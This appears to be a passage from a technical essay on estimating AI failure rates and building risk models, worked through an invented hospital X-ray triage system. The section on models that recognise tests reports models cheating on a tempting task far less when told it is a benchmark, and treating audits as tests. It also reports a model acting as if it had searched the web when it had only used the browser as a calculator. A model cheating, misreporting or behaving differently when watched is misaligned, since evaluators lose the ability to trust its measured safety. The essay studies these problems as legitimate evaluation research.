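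Another problem is when the agent is asked for its confidence. Rabanser and colleagues asked after the task, when the agent would already have cancelled the appointment. Earlier estimates are worse. Halfway through the long tasks in *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents stated 77% confidence on average but went on to succeed 31% of the time. Training may improve these estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence that matched the final outcome, and its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 in a simulated household. The agent learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but was less able to distinguish good and bad attempts at the same task.

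### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average can hide a rare disaster. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average. Their results include a milder example, in which the least accurate agent broke a rule in about a third of its tasks but scored 0.77 for safety, so including safety would have raised its overall score from 0.69 to 0.71.

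The safety score has the same weakness on a smaller scale. To calculate it, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, where a minor one counts as 0.25 and the worst as 1, and subtract the result from 1. An agent that makes a minor slip in 4% of tasks and an agent that destroys a database in 1% therefore both score 0.99. They credit the product of frequency and severity to Kaplan and Garrick, who called it misleading for this reason.

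GPT-4o also judged the violations and their severity. It is older and weaker than many of the agents it judged, and any violation it missed counted as good behaviour, so newer models could appear to have improved partly because their violations were harder to spot. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the judge has reliability problems and plan to add human checks. Even without a better score, the hospital could limit the damage by having ordinary software block every cancellation until a member of staff confirms it.

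## Estimating how often a system will fail in use

How much staff need to check a system depends partly on how often it will fail. Tests can give an upper limit for the failure rate if the test cases resemble those that arise in use.

### What a run without failures supports

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of its inputs, and a tester runs *n* independent tests. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the upper limit, the tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

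(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At any higher failure rate, the chance of a run with no failures would be below 5%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit.

If the invented hospital's software puts 59 out of 59 urgent X-rays at the top of the list, the hospital can claim with about 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, because software that missed 5% of urgent cases would catch all 59 only about 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). If the software misses two in 100, the observed rate is 2% but the upper limit is about 6.2%, because software that missed 6.2% of urgent cases would still miss two or fewer in 100 about 5% of the time. The vendor's result, 12 misses in 400, gives an upper limit of 4.8%, which is well below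 the 10% the vendor's claim allows, if the test cases resemble next year's patients.

The time needed rises quickly as claims get stricter. At 400 collapsed lungs a year, the hospital needs about eight weeks to collect 59 cases. To support a miss rate below 1%, it needs 299 cases without a miss, which takes nine months. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 such cases, or seven and a half years.

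For a system that runs continuously, the same rule applies to hours. To support a rate of one failure per billion hours, a figure familiar from aviation, the system would have to run for about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years, without failing. A thousand copies running day and night would still need 342 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours.

The rule is easy to misuse because tests are often less independent than they look. If X-rays of the same patient always succeed or fail together, 59 X-rays of 20 patients count as only 20 tests, and the limit rises from 5% to 14%. Similarly, if an AI agent succeeds on mostly the same tasks each time, five runs of 20 tasks give much less information than one run of 100 tasks.

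The tester also has to count every attempt. Suppose a vendor has 14 versions of its software, all of which miss 5% of urgent cases, and submits the first version that handles 59 urgent cases without a miss. Each version has a 4.8% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. A clean run also only means that nobody noticed a failure. If reviewers catch 80% of the misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is 3/(0.8*n*), which for 59 cases is about 6.4%.

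### The operational profile

A system's overall failure rate also depends on what people use it for. The operational profile is the probability of each kind of input in real use. To calculate the overall failure rate, the tester multiplies each kind's probability by its error rate and adds up the results. At the invented hospital, an error means the software puts an X-ray in the wrong part of the list.

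| Kind of X-ray | Share of use | Error rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing patients, fixed machines | 70% | 1% | 0.7 points |
| Patients in bed, portable machine | 25% | 4% | 1.0 points |
| Patients with recent chest surgery | 5% | 30% | 1.5 points |

The overall failure rate is 3.2%, and almost half of it comes from the rarest kind. If the hospital opens a surgical ward and the shares of the three kinds become 65%, 25% and 10%, the rate rises to 4.65%, even though the software is unchanged.

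A test set with equal numbers of each kind of patient would give an error rate of 11.7% until the tester reweighted it. But a representative sample of 200 X-rays would include only ten from surgical patients. If the software got three of those ten wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate on surgical patients would run from 7% to 65%, so this group could contribute anywhere from 0.3 to 3.3 percentage points to the overall error rate.

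Chatbot requests are too varied to list in a table, but a developer can sample them from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team used the share of bad replies as a forecast and compared it with real traffic after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

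When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and a comparison was possible, the forecasts were right 92% of the time about whether it would rise or fall. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time.

Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment,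 the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A tester with nearly the right mix of inputs can therefore still get the wrong rate if the test conditions differ from those in real use.

Outside auditors rarely have access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is a surprisingly small loss of accuracy for such old data, though the result is for chat rather than for agents with tools.

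Sampling is of little use for estimating the rate of very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 90% chance of containing none.

### Combining the profile with evidence of robustness

An ordinary test checks single points, while an operational profile covers every input that might occur. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to fill in the space between the points with evidence of local robustness, that is, of whether small changes to an input alter the decision. They demonstrate the method on points in a square, each with one of two labels:

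1. **Divide the input space into cells.** The cells have to be so small that every point in a cell has the same correct label. The closest points with different labels were about 0.004 apart, so the team used 250 × 250 cells, or 62,500.
2. **Estimate how often each cell occurs.** The team placed a smooth bump over each data point and added the bumps together, a method called kernel density estimation.
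3. **Estimate the misclassification rate in each cell.** The team tried random points in the cell and compared the model's answers with the correct label, which they took from the data points in that cell. In an empty cell, the model's own majority answer counted as correct. In a cell with conflicting labels, they set the rate to 100%.
4. **Combine the results.** If *Opᵢ* is the probability of cell *i* and *λᵢ* its misclassification rate, the overall rate is

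*λ* = Σᵢ *Opᵢ* × *λᵢ*

The team also combined the uncertainty in each estimate to get an upper bound.

The estimated misclassification rate was 0.49%, but the same model got 1.8% of ordinary test points wrong. Dong and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the model is robust. But if the test points came from the same source as real inputs, 1.8% directly estimates the same rate, and the method missed most of the errors. The rule for empty cells could be one reason, because if the model gets a whole empty cell wrong, that wrong answer is treated as the correct label. The bumps were also wide, about a fifth of the square, which would shift probability away from the crowded boundary between the two labels, where most errors happen.

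The upper bound also has a problem. Dong and colleagues give it as 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. By their formula, the 97.5% bound is the estimate plus 1.96 standard deviations. They list a variance of 0.000004, which gives a standard deviation of 0.002 and a bound of nearly 0.9%. The published bound matches the formula only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation, not the variance.

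#### Underwater and on the ground

With 250 divisions per dimension, ten dimensions produce about 10²⁴ cells, and each camera image in the underwater study consists of 196,608 numbers. Dong and colleagues therefore use a neural network to compress each image to a few numbers (eight for the underwater vehicle), estimate the operational profile from those, and measure robustness only around a random sample of images.

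They tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, such as a pipe and an oil barrel, and on a real wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs. For each, they compared a normally trained model with one trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes. They also measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

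Underwater, the second kind of training lowered average precision on test images from 0.917 to 0.854, but it also lowered the estimated misclassification rate. On the ground, average precision fell from 0.988 to 0.801, and for one-way signs it fell from 0.990 to 0.520. Dong and colleagues conclude that the training may have made the robot less reliable overall, because the gain in robustness did not make up for the lost accuracy. Average precision cannot confirm the misclassification estimates, which they plot as curves, because it measures something else. Confirming them would require counting misclassifications on later missions.

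#### Where the assumptions fail

The method assumes that the dataset represents real use. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is often false, because developers tend to collect similar numbers of each kind of input. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, which presented the first version of the method, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out that ordinary accuracy testing depends on the same assumption.

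Other assumptions hold less well as the input space grows. Most cells are empty and will remain so, which leaves little data to estimate how often each occurs or what its correct label is. The version for images also counts only the uncertainty from sampling and ignores the uncertainty in the profile and in the robustness estimates.

Inputs in the same small cell may have different correct labels. In the underwater study, each pixel could change by 0.06 of the brightness range, or about 15 steps out of 255. For chest X-rays, a cell of that size could contain images both with and without the faint line that marks a collapsed lung.

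The weighting in the image version also looks wrong. The method picks images at random from the dataset and then weights each one by how common such images are. If the dataset represents real use, common images are already more likely to be picked, so the method counts their frequency twice. For the invented hospital's three kinds of X-ray, the result would be 1.5% instead of 3.2%, assuming each kind takes up an equal part of the input space. A plain average over the randomly chosen images would avoid the double counting.

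Dong and colleagues doubt that any equally rigorous method could rely on weaker assumptions. They may be right, but the four steps are more useful for listing what someone would need to know than for estimating failure rates for image models.

### Adding earlier evidence

The rule of three uses only the test results, while Bayesian methods also use what was known before the test. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. In the simplest version, the prior has the same effect as a number of tests already run.

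Suppose the vendor reports that an earlier version of its software handled 1,000 urgent X-rays at another hospital without a miss. The assessor could ignore this and treat all miss rates as equally likely, count each earlier case as a full test, or count each as a tenth of a test because the software version and patients were different. The table shows the rate that the true miss rate is 95% likely to be below.

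| Use of the earlier evidence | Before new tests | After 59 cases, no misses | After 400 cases, 12 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 95% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Counted at a tenth (100 cases) | 2.9% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| Counted in full (1,000 cases) | 0.30% | 0.28% | 1.4% |

If the earlier evidence counts in full, the 59 new cases barely affect the estimate. The assessor can report a miss rate below 0.3%, but almost all of that confidence comes from evidence on another version of the software at another hospital. The problem is worse in the last column, where the software has just missed 3% of urgent cases, yet the calculation puts the true rate below 1.4%.

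An assessor can catch an unsuitable prior by checking whether it is compatible with the test results. At a miss rate of 0.3%, the chance of 12 or more misses in 400 cases is less than one in 100 million, so the sensible conclusion is that the earlier evidence doesn't apply. This check doesn't help when the new test is small and finds no misses, which is when a vendor has most to gain from a generous prior. It is better for the assessor to agree the prior before seeing the results, and also to report the estimate under a sceptical prior.

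The most dangerous kind of prior gives some failure rates a probability of zero. If an assessor rules out any miss rate above 1%, the estimate will stay at or below 1% even if the software misses 100 cases out of 100.

Some methods need only part of a probability distribution from the assessor. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the miss rate is at most 0.1%, but says nothing about the other 1%. In the worst case, there is a 1% probability that the software always fails, so the chance of a miss on the next case is about 1.1%. Fifty-nine cases without a miss rule out this scenario, and the worst case consistent with the assessor's belief falls to about 0.11%. This calculation assumes the worst about what the assessor left open, but it still depends on the 99% being right. Zhao and colleagues mention several Bayesian methods for traditional software, including ones for systems that have not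 failed in testing, and say that the prior knowledge these methods need is hard to obtain for deep learning.

### When tests stop resembling use

All these calculations are invalid if the tests differ from real use in a way that affects how often the system fails. A September 2026 update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish that a system is reliable across settings.

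Users change over time. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. They suggest sampling the most recent conversations, but people will ask a new model for things the old one couldn't do, and the old conversations won't contain those requests. The invented hospital has an easier job because it can let the software score every X-ray for two months without changing the reading order, which would give it about 67 cases of collapsed lung from its own current patients.

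The system also changes, and strictly speaking, test results apply only to the version that produced them. If the vendor updates the software every month, the hospital sees about 33 collapsed lungs between updates, and even a month without a miss supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 8.7%. The hospital can carry over some evidence from the previous version, but it has to decide how much, which is the same problem as choosing a prior.

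Test material can also leak into training data. If a model has already seen 20 of 59 test cases, a run with no failures counts as only 39 tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 5% to 7.4%. Using new test material avoids this. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability on older software vulnerabilities but worried that the model might have seen them, so it built another test using vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

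#### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently when it recognises an evaluation. In a study by Williams and colleagues, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones. A model's ability to recognise a test doesn't prove that it acts on that recognition. References to being evaluated appeared in the model's reasoning in 1.2–26.8% of cases in alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception, compared with 0.018% in real use.

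peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect on behaviour more directly. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but an evaluator who had seen only the 7% would have underestimated the rate without the warning by a factor of almost five.

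Running more tests of the same kind does not correct this. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of the tests and never fails in those. If it fails in a share *f* of all the tests, its failure rate in the others is

*f* / (1 − *a*)

If *f* is 2% and *a* is 43%, the rate is 3.5%. If the model recognises 99% of tests, only ten of 1,000 tests without a failure provide evidence about ordinary use, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 26% instead of 0.3%.

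The 43% figure is real, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites it as the share of audit transcripts in which Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the influence made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the measured failure rate, and the formula gives only the result of one pessimistic assumption.

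The problem is growing. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Developers could run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test and publish both failure rates. They could also, as Williams and colleagues did, publish a forecast next to the failure rate they later observe in real use, which would show outsiders how far to trust the next forecast.

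## Building a risk model from hazard to harm

A failure rate measures how often a system makes mistakes, and many mistakes don't injure anyone. If the invented hospital's software puts 5% of urgent X-rays at the bottom of the reading list, a radiologist will still read some of them within the hour, while others will wait until morning. The rate also leaves out how many urgent patients there are and what a delay does to them.

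A risk model fills in those steps. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that most work on advanced AI either builds scenarios or estimates risks, and seldom links the two. Developers often measure what an AI model can do, such as how well it solves hacking exercises. Touzet and colleagues count such a score only as an input to a risk model, because it isn't in units of harm.

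A complete scenario names the event that starts it, the conditions it needs, what happens next, which safeguards could stop it, and the final harm. A scenario at the invented hospital might start when the manufacturer updates the portable machine overnight. Its images become darker, but nobody notices. The software gives a collapsed lung a low score, and the X-ray joins the ordinary queue at 7 p.m. A radiologist opens it at 8 the next morning, by which time the patient needs intensive care.

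Touzet and colleagues warn against treating a safety case as a substitute for building a risk model. People who write a safety case look for evidence that a system is safe, and they can produce a convincing argument without considering the overnight update.

### Drawing the boundary

The analyst has to decide what counts as the system before listing hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, warn against drawing the boundary around the algorithm alone, because the hazards are in its surroundings. If the hospital's system is defined as only the software that turns an image into a score, the worst outcome the risk model can include is a wrong score. To include harm to a patient, the boundary has to take in the scanners, the reading list, the night shift and the vendor's updates.

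Bloomfield and Rushby attribute failures of modern aircraft to mistakes in the safety requirements. They attribute none of the accidents to software that didn't meet its requirements. They also point out that safeguards create new hazards. For example, a fire suppression system in an electronics bay can fail. Engineers therefore repeat the analysis after each change until they stop finding new hazards. The hospital would have to do the same if it added a drift alarm, since staff might start to ignore an alarm that went off every week.

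### Looking for ways to fail

In **failure mode and effects analysis** (FMEA), a team maps a process and lists how each step could fail, why, and with what effect. It scores each failure for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, then ranks the failures by the product of the three scores, called the risk priority number.

A list of failure modes can omit the most common one. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) compared two English hospital teams' analyses of the use of two antibiotics with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of types that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were doses that patients never received. Perhaps teams that review the steps staff take find it hard to notice that a step might be missed. The sample is small and incident reports are also incomplete,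 but neither team's list included missed doses, however many there really were.

The ranking is also unsound. A failure scored 3, 8 and 8 gets the same product, 192, as one scored 8, 3 and 8, but raising the severity (the first score) by one point in each gives 256 and 216. The scores are only ranks, so a severity of 8 isn't twice a severity of 4, and Shebl and colleagues conclude that multiplying them is mathematically invalid. According to *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, concerns of this kind led American and German car-industry bodies to revise the method. FMEA also considers failures one at a time, so it tends to miss combinations of them.

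**System-theoretic process analysis** (STPA) is better at finding accidents in which nothing breaks. Its developer, Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control. *RL-STPA* (2026) lists five steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, the hazards and the system boundary.
2. Draw who or what controls what, and the feedback each controller gets.
3. For each control action, look for conditions in which it would be unsafe.
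4. Work out why that could happen.
5. Write safety requirements that prevent it.

At the invented hospital, moving an X-ray to the top of the list is a control action, and it can come too late. Suppose the radiologist checks the top of the list at 5 p.m., sees nothing urgent and starts on the routine work. If a high score arrives at 5:05, the patient waits even though the software and network worked correctly and the radiologist made no mistake.

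In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found many hazards of this sort in their design for a robot that supports patients with weak upper bodies during breast X-rays, when staff can't hold them because of the radiation. The team combined STPA with a method that applies five guide words to each service the robot provides: omission, commission (acting without a reason), early, late and value. The guide word "omission" might also have helped the antibiotic teams. Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading what the robot was doing. Because the team analysed a prototype, they can't tell how often these hazards would hurt anyone.

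STPA doesn't supply that number either, because it identifies unsafe actions and derives requirements without estimating probabilities. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that it also takes a lot of expert labour.

### Trees and networks

A **fault tree** starts from one unwanted event and works back to its causes. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. The analyst supplies the causes and their probabilities. The tree then gives the probability of the unwanted event and the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of causes that produce it. For late treatment at the invented hospital, there are two:

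- the software misses an urgent X-ray in normal conditions, and the routine reading comes too late
- an unnoticed data shift makes the software miss an urgent X-ray, and the routine reading comes too late

Late reading is in both sets, so faster reading would reduce the risk from either.

Fault trees can produce tiny probabilities that depend on the assumption that parts fail independently. Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga (2023), in *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams*, work through an example in which one branch requires four parts to fail together, two of them from a group of three. If each part has a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the branch has a probability of about three in a trillion. If all the parts shared a power supply that failed one time in a million, a power failure alone would be over 300,000 times as likely as that. A fault tree also covers only one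 unwanted event, and *Reliability Modeling and Analysis of Communication Networks* (2016) adds that it is accurate only if the analyst has anticipated all the significant causes.

An **event tree** runs forwards from one starting event, such as an urgent X-ray, and branches at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path's outcome. The branches are usually yes or no, so treatment an hour late may count the same as treatment a day late. Analysts often put a fault tree and an event tree on either side of a central event to make a "bow-tie" diagram.

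A **Bayesian network** replaces a fault tree's AND and OR gates with conditional probabilities, such as the probability of a miss given a shift. *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (2013) describes how to convert a fault tree into a Bayesian network, then add common causes and variables with more than two states. Analysts can also use the network to reason backwards from an observed failure to its likely cause. However, it requires more numbers, since an event with four yes-or-no causes can need 16 conditional probabilities. Touzet and colleagues caution that the arrows between causes and effects are a strong assumption and hard to check.

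### The X-ray calculation

Suppose 200 patients at the invented hospital each year have a finding so urgent that a long wait would harm them. An unnoticed data shift affects 10% of their X-rays. The software misses 5% of urgent X-rays normally and 20% during a shift. Radiologists promptly read everything the software flags, and the later routine reading fails to catch 20% of the misses in time.

| Conditions | Urgent X-rays | Software misses | Treated too late |
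|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 180 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Unnoticed shift | 20 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Total | 200 | 13 | 2.6 |

In one line, the expected harm is

200 × (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.20) × 0.2 = 2.6 cases a year

The 10% describes the data, the 5% and 20% miss rates describe the software's reliability and robustness, and the final 20% depends on people. The hospital can find out which matters most by changing one number at a time.

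| Change | Cases a year |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 |
| A monitor finds and corrects 80% of shifts | 2.12 |
| A monitor finds and corrects every shift | 2.0 |
| The normal miss rate falls from 5% to 2.5% | 1.7 |
| Routine reading fails on 10% of misses instead of 20% | 1.3 |

The monitor helps surprisingly little. A shift quadruples the miss rate, but normal conditions are so much more common that they still account for 1.8 of the 2.6 cases. The hospital would gain more by spending the money on faster reading.

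That advice depends on the 10% figure, the one the hospital is least likely to know because the shifts go unnoticed. If the shifts affected half of the urgent X-rays, the expected harm would be 5.0 cases a year, and the same monitor would prevent 2.4 of them.

A Bayesian network would let the hospital update the probability of a shift after each miss. The probability starts at 10% and rises to 0.02/0.065, or 31%, after one miss. If the software also misses the next urgent X-ray under the same conditions, the probability rises to 64%, which is a good reason to check the scanners.

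### When safeguards fail together

The calculation uses the radiologists' failure rate on X-rays that the software has missed. A hospital might instead measure how often they fail on urgent X-rays in general, find 20%, and use that. This is correct only if the two failures are independent. Dependence means that one failure changes the probability of the other:

*P*(both fail) = *P*(software fails) × *P*(radiologist fails | software fails)

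Suppose radiologists look less carefully at an X-ray because the software put it at the bottom of the list, so that 40% of misses go uncaught. Expected harm doubles to 5.2 cases a year, although the software's accuracy has not changed.

A doubling is plausible. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, gave radiologists chest X-rays with verdicts from a sham AI. When the AI wrongly called a cancer normal, the radiologists missed it between 20.7% and 33.0% of the time, compared with 2.7% without the verdict. The 20.7% rate came from a session in which the sham AI also drew boxes around suspicious areas on other images. This was a pilot study with five radiologists and only four such cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a larger experiment with mammograms, also using a simulated AI, in which wrong suggestions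 reduced very experienced readers' accuracy from 82.3% to 45.5% and inexperienced readers' from 79.7% to 19.8%.

Data from a real system show the same pattern, though the cause is less certain. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 93,326 chest X-rays at five English hospital trusts. Among the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, the AI found nothing abnormal in 55 and the human reader found nothing abnormal in 86. Both found nothing abnormal in 33 patients, compared with the roughly eight expected if their results were independent.

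The readers could see the AI's marks, which may have swayed them. But some cancers are hard for anyone to see on an X-ray, and that would also make the readers and the AI miss the same ones. Hiding the AI's verdict until the radiologist has decided would help only with the first cause.

A data shift can also be a common cause. Suppose the darker images also make collapsed lungs harder for the invented hospital's radiologists to see, so they fail to catch 50% of misses during a shift and 20% otherwise. With 9 misses expected outside a shift and 4 during one, the expected harm is 9 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.5, or 3.8 cases. An analyst who used the radiologists' average failure rate over all urgent X-rays, 23%, would get only 3.0.

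Dependence can also make bad years more likely without changing the average. If the shift affects scattered X-rays throughout the year, the chance of eight or more late treatments in a year is about 0.5%. If instead one year in ten has a shift that lasts all year, the hospital can expect two late treatments in a normal year and eight in a year with the shift. The average is still 2.6, but the chance of eight or more in a year rises to nearly 6%.

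### Compared with what?

Whether 2.6 cases a year is good or bad depends on what would happen without the software. If the hospital used to read X-rays in order of arrival and reached 15% of the urgent ones too late, that was 30 cases a year, and the software is a great improvement. But if a doctor used to glance at every X-ray within an hour, so that only 1% of the urgent ones were read too late, and the hospital dropped this check when it bought the software, then harm rose from 2.0 cases a year to 2.6. The software reduces harm only if more than 1.3% of urgent X-rays would be read too late without it.

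*Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), from the US Food and Drug Administration, uses a queueing model to show that triage software saves more time in hospitals where radiologists are busy and short-staffed.

The comparison also has to include patients whose condition the software doesn't look for. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), also at the FDA, simulated a radiologist's queue of brain scans in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*. Software that flagged blocked arteries and one kind of bleeding shortened the wait for patients with those conditions, but patients with another urgent kind of bleeding, which no software flagged, waited longer.

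In a simpler version with software only for blocked arteries, loosening the cut-off at first saved more time for patients with blockages. Beyond a false alarm rate of about 20%, loosening it further saved them less time, while the delay for patients with bleeding grew from under 15 minutes to about 50. Mastrianni and colleagues haven't yet been able to confirm the multi-disease results in a real clinic.

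Suppose 50 patients a year at the invented hospital have a misplaced feeding tube, which the software does not check for, and the share whose X-rays a radiologist reads too late rises from 15% to 20%. That adds 2.5 cases a year, almost as many as the total calculated above. A model that covered only the software's own misses would leave out these cases.

Faster reading doesn't always lead to faster care. Woznitza and colleagues turned the AI's prioritisation on or off at random each day. Prioritisation cut the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34, but the median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups, and the time to a cancer diagnosis did not differ significantly. They think the reports didn't come early enough to change later steps, perhaps because hospitals lacked the capacity to act on them. Readers had the AI's findings in both groups, so the trial tested only the reordering,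 not the AI as a whole. A collapsed lung also differs from a suspected cancer because a doctor can treat it within minutes. Still, any claim that triage reduces harm needs evidence of what happens to patients after their images are read.

### Surviving the worst case and adding up all the cases

The X-ray calculation is a small **probabilistic analysis**. Analysts try to list every known path to harm, estimate the likelihood and severity of each as realistically as they can, and add up the results to produce a risk profile. Somebody must then compare the profile with a risk threshold. The profile leaves out any path nobody thought of, and it can look precise even when the numbers are guesses.

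In a **deterministic analysis**, engineers choose a few severe but credible events, make pessimistic assumptions about everything else, and check whether the system stays within fixed limits. They don't have to estimate how often the events occur. The analysis doesn't cover events they didn't choose, and it doesn't estimate how much harm to expect in an average year.

Touzet and colleagues found a mixture of the two in all five industries they reviewed, from nuclear power to finance, and they want the same for advanced AI. They see three obstacles to the deterministic part:

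- General-purpose models can do so many things that nobody can write a complete list of credible accidents.
- Models sometimes find ways around safety rules.
- Nobody can directly test some of the worst outcomes, such as losing control of an AI system.

They therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety developers can prove, and argue that for some harms the probability must be zero.

The obstacles are real, but a deterministic analysis can't establish that the risk is zero. It shows that a system survives the listed events under stated assumptions, which could be false. Kaplan and Garrick's point that safeguards can reduce a risk but never eliminate it applies here too.

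Deterministic analysis is more useful for the parts around an AI model that people do understand. At the invented hospital, the specified bad case could be a Friday night when the software gives every X-ray a score of 0 and only one radiologist is on duty. A radiologist must open every urgent X-ray within four hours. If the list falls back to order of arrival and the queue is 15 hours long, the hospital fails, however rare the fault is. It could pass by adding a rule that moves any X-ray still unread after three hours to the top, provided that one radiologist can keep up with the work. The rule would work whether the cause was a data shift, poisoned training data or something nobody had thought of, because it doesn't use the scores.

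## Putting numbers on risks that have few precedents

The invented hospital could get most of the numbers in its X-ray calculation by counting, but not the share of urgent X-rays that an unnoticed data shift affects. For many risks from advanced AI, almost none of the numbers can be counted, because nobody has records of how criminals used an AI model that doesn't exist yet. Analysts fill such gaps with expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for estimates.

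### Asking specialists

SaferAI, an organisation that builds risk models for AI, uses a procedure named IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe its four steps:

1. Each expert makes an estimate alone.
2. The experts compare their estimates and explain their reasons.
3. Each expert makes a second estimate, which may be the same as the first.
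4. The organisers combine the second estimates.

For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. Experts tend to be overconfident, and having them choose their own limits before stating their confidence is supposed to reduce this.

Suppose three specialists at the invented hospital estimate the share of urgent X-rays that an unnoticed shift will affect next year. Their first guesses are 4%, 8% and 30%, which would mean between 2.2 and 3.8 late treatments a year. They then discuss their guesses. The specialist who said 30% was counting shifts too small to change any score, and another specialist describes a scanner update at a different hospital that went unnoticed for four months. Their new guesses are 6%, 12% and 15%, which average 11%.

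The discussion cleared up a misunderstanding and spread a useful fact. But the three specialists' estimates might also have converged because one of them was persuasive, so their agreement is weak evidence that 11% is right.

### From ranges to a distribution

In another invented example, 20 criminal groups each attempt five cyberattacks a year. AI then raises the number of attempts by 50% and doubles the success rate.

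| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 20 | 20 |
| Attempts per group each year | 5 | 7.5 |
| Success rate | 2% | 4% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected damage per year | $2 million | $6 million |

All these inputs are uncertain. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each input from the range the experts gave, calculates the damage, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of results.

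Suppose analysts are 90% sure that each of the four inputs without AI lies between half and double its best guess. Multiplying the four lowest values gives $125,000 a year, and multiplying the four highest gives $32 million. The 90% range would be that wide only if the errors all went the same way, which is unlikely. If the errors are independent and each input is as likely to be double its best guess as half of it, 90% of the simulated results lie between $0.5 million and $8 million. The middle result is still $2 million, but the average is about $2.9 million, because the high results are further from the middle than the low ones.

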